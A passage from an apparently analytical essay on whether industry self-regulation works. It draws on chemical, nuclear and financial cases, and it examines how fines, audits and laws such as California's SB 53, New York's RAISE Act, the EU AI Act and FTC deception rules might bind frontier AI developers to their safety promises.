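Companies that polluted more than others in their industry were more likely to join. After joining, they improved no faster than non-members, and in some calculations they improved more slowly. That difference disappeared when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, but this control works only for companies that joined or left during the period, and few did. We can therefore be fairly confident that members didn't improve faster, but much less confident that they improved more slowly. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger (2013) later compared members' plants with statistically similar non-member plants and estimated that the programme had increased members' toxic air pollution by about 16 percent.

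The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling (2011) was more favourable to Responsible Care. It mentioned analysis suggesting that the programme succeeded through peer pressure, as executives of leading companies pressed laggards at industry meetings. Such meetings certainly took place, but King and Lenox measured the factories' emissions, which are better evidence of whether the programme succeeded.

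Their study doesn't rule out that public pressure had an effect. The whole industry's emissions, weighted for toxicity, fell by nearly half over the period. Lenox attributed the fall mainly to public pressure and more efficient production in a student newspaper article, The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). If he is right, outsiders influenced the industry, but membership of the programme added nothing to their influence.

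The chemical industry was also subject to state enforcement throughout, since the EPA could fine any of these companies for breaking pollution laws. But the EPA had no role in the programme, and a company that ignored the codes was no more likely to hear from it. So a government's power to step in isn't enough to make a voluntary rule work if breaking the rule doesn't make government action more likely.

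By 2002 the association had replaced the codes with a new management system and added a compulsory security programme that outsiders verified. In a later article, Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King wrote that effective programmes discipline their members through pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation, and often have outsiders check compliance. He counts pressure from campaign groups as coercive, although these groups cannot use force, so even he doesn't think only a state can coerce members.

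### How nuclear operators police each other

American nuclear power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in December 1979, nine months after a reactor core partly melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. They feared that another accident anywhere could turn the public against all of them. Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other*, called the resulting improvement in safety a transformation and the institute's self-regulation a surprising success.

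The institute inspects each nuclear site about every two years. According to the oil spill commission, a team of about 20 people, some of them borrowed from other power companies, spends two weeks at the plant and several more on preparation and review. The institute then grades the plant from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year, the institute's president meets privately with the chief executives and reveals every site's grade. An executive whose plant has a 4 must explain it on the spot. A 5 triggers a shutdown, but no site had received one since the late 1980s.

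In a report on safety in the nuclear industry, StoneTurn (2011) called this "management by embarrassment". This non-coercive sanction differs from most reputational sanctions because the public never learns the grades. In 1985 a review commissioned by the industry recommended naming the best and worst plants, but the industry rejected the idea. The institute argues that staff speak more freely to its inspectors in private. That may be true, but keeping the grades secret leaves people who live near a badly run plant unable to put any pressure on it.

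The plants' insurer provides a second sanction. Power companies jointly own Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which covers damage at their sites. It may look at the grades, and it charges well-run plants less. A company that left the institute would have to show it had equally good oversight, and would probably lose its cover. Since the owners pay for each other's accidents, they have good reason to be strict.

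The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that can close a plant, stands behind both. The institute reports serious problems at particular plants to the NRC. King and Lenox quote Rees calling the agency a "regulatory gorilla in the closet".

The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows what state enforcement added to peer pressure. From December 1984 the institute's inspectors reported serious problems there, including employees who slept at work, but the company did too little in response. The NRC ordered the plant to shut down in March 1987, and the institute helped bring about the removal of the company's leaders only after that, in 1988. Peer pressure had failed for more than two years before the shutdown. It was still stronger in combination with the agency's order, which might not have removed the people responsible by itself.

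| | Responsible Care, 1990–1996 | Nuclear operators' institute |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 130 to 160 of about 1,500 companies | All 26 companies with plants, around 2010 |
| Competition between members | Normal | Weak, because of regulation |
| Who checked | Each company checked itself | Inspectors from the institute and from other companies |
| What followed a bad result | Gentle pressure and offers of help | Embarrassment, dearer insurance and, in serious cases, a report to the NRC |
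| Evidence of success | Members improved no faster than others | Safety improved greatly, but with no non-members to compare |

The comparison supports the view that peer pressure needs a state behind it, but doesn't prove it, because the industries differed in several other ways. There were few nuclear companies, and they mostly sold power in separate regions at regulated prices. A careless company couldn't take its neighbour's customers, so it had little temptation, in the sense used for AI developers, to break the rules. The insurer alone might also have been enough to keep companies in line.

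Like the nuclear companies, frontier developers are few and an accident at one could damage all of them, but they also compete, as the chemical companies do. If they founded an institute like the nuclear industry's, with grades that only their chief executives saw, each would learn which of its competitors was weakest on safety. But a developer about to overtake the others might accept an embarrassing meeting for $400 million, as in the invented example.

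### Which companies keep their promises to police themselves

The EPA has run a programme that offers lower penalties to companies that look for their own violations and report them. Michael Toffel and Jodi Short studied facilities that committed to doing this. Government Executive's *Assessing the New Regulatory Regime* (2008) reports that these facilities had fewer abnormal releases of toxic chemicals afterwards, and that regulators inspected them less. But the improvement came from facilities with clean records, and Toffel and Short found no evidence of improvement among those that had often broken the rules.

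In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied American facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003 to see which companies follow through on a commitment to regulate themselves. Companies were more likely to follow through if regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and less likely if they had poor compliance records. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can draw on companies' wish to do the right thing but can't replace enforcement that deters violations.

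They also found that companies followed through more often when they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of penalties. The threat may have weakened companies' motivation, or those that volunteered unprompted may have been more willing to begin with. The study can't fully separate these explanations. Either way, the findings suggest that a regulator should inspect often but rarely threaten penalties, at least while a company cooperates.

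For AI, the result on poor records is the most worrying, because binding rules matter most for careless companies. Regulators would be wrong to give frontier developers the lighter inspections that facilities received after promising to police themselves, unless the developers had already shown they could be trusted.

### When a fine weakens a rule

In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) studied parents who collected their children late from ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. The centres closed at 4 p.m., and a teacher had to wait with any child whose parents hadn't come. For the first four weeks the researchers only counted late pick-ups. Then six of the centres, chosen at random, began to charge 10 shekels (less than $3 at the time) for a delay of ten minutes or more, while the other four changed nothing.

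Late collections at the six centres rose from an average of about 8 a week each before the fine to about 16 while it was in force. The centres dropped the fine after 12 weeks, and in the last four weeks the average was nearly 19. At the other four centres, the average fell slightly, from 10 to about 8.

The paper's title suggests one explanation. Parents had felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting, but once they were paying for the extra time, they thought of it as a service. Gneezy and Rustichini also develop another explanation, which is that the contract hadn't mentioned lateness, so parents may have worried that something unpleasant would happen if they were late too often, such as losing their place. They learned from the fine that the worst consequence was 10 shekels. Both explanations fit the fact that lateness stayed high when the fine ended.

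The opposite happened in the French town of Asnières-sur-Seine, which began to fine late parents at its 32 after-school centres in January 2013. Late collections fell from an average of about 159 a month to 96, according to *La construction d'une sanction* (Deschamps and Pénin, 2014). The town had consulted parents beforehand and told them about the trouble that lateness caused the staff. The fine rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the town could exclude a child as a last resort. Deschamps and Pénin credit all of this for the difference from Haifa. They had no comparison group, so we can't tell which part mattered, or whether lateness would have fallen anyway. But the possibility of exclusion would remove the reassurance that a small fine gave parents in Haifa.

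A fine is therefore most likely to backfire when people already follow a rule out of conscience or vague fear, and the fine is small, fixed and clearly the worst that can happen. Gneezy and Rustichini thought that no parent would come late if the fine were very large. Even under these conditions, a fine doesn't always backfire. The small fine that Tyran and Feld imposed in their experiment did little to increase cooperation, but it didn't reduce it.

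Suppose, in the invented example, that the developer would give up as much as $100 million to follow the testing rule for its own sake, and a new law adds a $1 million fine for breaking it. If the fine leads managers to think of an early release as something they can buy, and the amount they would give up falls by just 2 percent, that $2 million drop exceeds the fine and the rule is weaker than before. Companies probably take a finding that they broke the law more seriously than a parking ticket, since customers and insurers may react to it. But a low maximum penalty is a risky way to support a rule that people partly follow by choice.

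### When the state's own rules don't bind

A law with a fine attached may be binding in obligation but not in effect. The developer in the invented example gains $400 million by skipping the test. If the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, it would profit even if it were certain to be caught. Expected fines would exceed the gain only if there were more than 400 separate violations, or more than 2,000 if each had only a 20 percent chance of detection.

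Penalties tied to a company's size are much heavier. If the developer in the illustration has a turnover of $40 billion a year, a plausible figure given Anthropic's revenue in 2026, a fine of 3 percent would be $1.2 billion. With a 20 percent chance of detection, the expected fine is $240 million, still less than $400 million. The fine would deter the developer only if the chance of detection rose above a third.

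Other sanctions can make up the shortfall. If the same discovery also cost the developer more than $800 million in lost business, the total loss would exceed $2 billion, and a 20 percent chance of it would be enough to deter the developer. Neither that loss of business nor the regulator's penalty would be enough on its own.

A regulator may also fail to use its power. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large hole in the steel lid of the reactor, leaving only a thin lining to hold in the pressure. StoneTurn notes that the NRC had put the plant in its top category shortly before. The agency's inspector general concluded that the cost of a shutdown could influence staff at headquarters. The nuclear institute was also inspecting the plant, so peers, insurer and regulator all failed.

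Regulators sometimes supervise an industry less because it has promised to regulate itself. In 2004 the US Securities and Exchange Commission let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. The SEC's chairman ended the programme in 2008, during the financial crisis, and called it "fundamentally flawed". The oil spill commission cites this as a warning, along with a voluntary plan by electricity companies for storing toxic coal ash. Federal regulators had held back because of the plan, and in 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons. A voluntary rule can therefore leave people less safe than no rule if it leads the state to stop supervising the industry.

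### Laws that turn safety promises into duties

Several governments have started to attach penalties to the kind of safety policy that AI companies used to write voluntarily.

| Law | Main duties | Maximum penalty | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents | $1 million per violation | In force since January 1, 2026 |
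| New York's RAISE Act | Similar, with 72 hours to report an incident | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | In force from January 1, 2027 |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | For the most capable models, assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2, 2025; fines possible since August 2, 2026 |

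SB 53's main duties apply to companies with revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. These companies must explain how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, roughly those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause a billion dollars in damage. They must then do what they have written, and they may not make materially false statements about whether they have. Only the state's attorney general can sue for penalties.

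This is an important change, because a company now has a legal duty to follow a framework it could once ignore without legal penalty. But the company still writes the framework. SB 53 doesn't require an outsider to test a model before release, so the rule in the invented example would be a legal duty only if the developer had put it in its own framework. The developer could also remove the rule, as long as it published the change and its reasons within 30 days. The law was already in force in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, and didn't prevent the change.

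A law of this kind may even discourage promises. If breaking a strict framework brings a penalty and publishing a vague one doesn't, a cautious lawyer will recommend the vague one. Regulators can prevent this only by setting minimum requirements for a framework's content.

New York's legislature originally passed a stricter bill, with penalties ten times as high and a ban on releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of grave harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that the legislature bring it closer to California's law. Compared with the $400 million in the invented example, neither state's penalty is nearly large enough to deter a developer by itself.

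California added laws on auditing in September 2026, and Illinois has its own measure, SB 315. Auditing can raise the chance of detection, but it can't make up for a low maximum penalty. If the penalty is $1 million, the developer in the illustration would still be $399 million better off breaking the rule, even with a perfect auditor. But an auditor can give customers, insurers and investors a finding they trust, and their reaction could cost the developer far more than the fine. In that case, the state would mainly be contributing information.

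The European rules come closest to a complete pyramid. The European Commission can ask a company for documents, evaluate its model, demand that it reduce a risk, and fine it. At the top of the pyramid, the Commission can restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the European market. For a developer with many European customers, losing that market could cost more than the fine. But a withdrawal comes after release, and it wouldn't stop the developer from selling the model elsewhere.

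Companies can show that they meet the European rules by following a code of practice, which independent experts drafted with the industry's help and the Commission published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Because Meta still has to obey the law, refusing to sign the code frees it from much less than refusing to sign the White House accord would. Companies have until August 2027 to make models that were on the market before August 2025 comply with the rules.

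### Broken promises as deception

In the US, a much older law could apply to a company's public promises. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act prohibits deceptive business practices. Under the FTC's 1983 policy, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning that it is likely to affect their choices. The FTC doesn't have to show that the company meant to deceive anyone.

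Suppose the developer in the invented example promises customers on its website that outsiders finish testing every model before release, then sells one without that testing. The FTC could argue that the promise was false and that customers relied on it. The company's public promise would have created the duty, so no law would have to require the test.

The FTC has used this method to hold companies to their own privacy promises. In 2011, Facebook settled charges that it had broken its promises about users' data, and accepted an order not to mislead users again. In 2019, it agreed to pay a $5 billion penalty for violating that order.

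But Facebook paid the $5 billion for breaking the order. For a first deception under Section 5, the FTC usually can't impose a fine, and in 2021 the Supreme Court ruled in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* that the agency couldn't use its usual route through the courts to recover customers' money either. A developer could keep the $400 million from its first early release, as in the illustration, and risk a serious penalty only the next time. Eight years passed between Facebook's settlement and its penalty, which is a long time in AI development.

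Wording is another problem, because a company that says it "aims to" finish a test hasn't clearly promised to. A company can also openly change its policy before doing something the old one ruled out, and then it hasn't misled anyone about its present policy. Finally, the law is designed to protect consumers. A promise to prevent the theft of model weights may matter a great deal to the public, but the FTC would have to argue that it affected people's decision to buy a chatbot. The remedy is poorly suited to people who were harmed but were never customers.

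The agency must also want to act. In 2024 it accused Rytr, a small company, of selling an AI tool that could write fake customer reviews, and obtained an order against the company. In December 2025, under new leadership, the agency cancelled the order on the grounds that it placed an unjustified burden on AI innovation. The case was about a product and not a safety promise, but it shows how quickly enforcement can change with an administration.

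State prosecutors can enforce similar laws, some of which set a penalty for each violation. In 2022 a California appeals court approved about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic implants, at $1,250 per violation. At that rate, a state would need to prove 320,000 violations to match the $400 million in the invented example. A developer with millions of customers could conceivably reach that number if a court counted each misleading message separately.

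### Federal law and the first dispute

When the six companies signed the White House accord in September 2026, no federal statute required a frontier developer to test a model before releasing it. Congress had argued less about such a requirement than about whether to block state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on those laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court. An executive order can't repeal a state's law, but a developer that expects the courts to strike the law down has less reason to spend money on obeying it.

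This affects voluntary rules too. Companies often restrain themselves to avoid regulation, as the biologists of 1974 partly did. If developers believe that the federal government will neither regulate them nor let the states do so, they lose that reason for restraint.

The first known dispute over SB 53 began within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, which it treated as having High capability in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing the model without safeguards that the company's own framework required for such models. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied, and that the framework was ambiguously worded and required those safeguards only for models that could also act independently for long periods.

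Before 2026 this would have been an argument about whether a company had kept its word. Now OpenAI had to defend its reading of its own text knowing that a court could decide the dispute. The attorney general's office wouldn't say whether it was investigating, and no penalty seems to be public. If the state sued and won, it could collect at most $1 million per violation.
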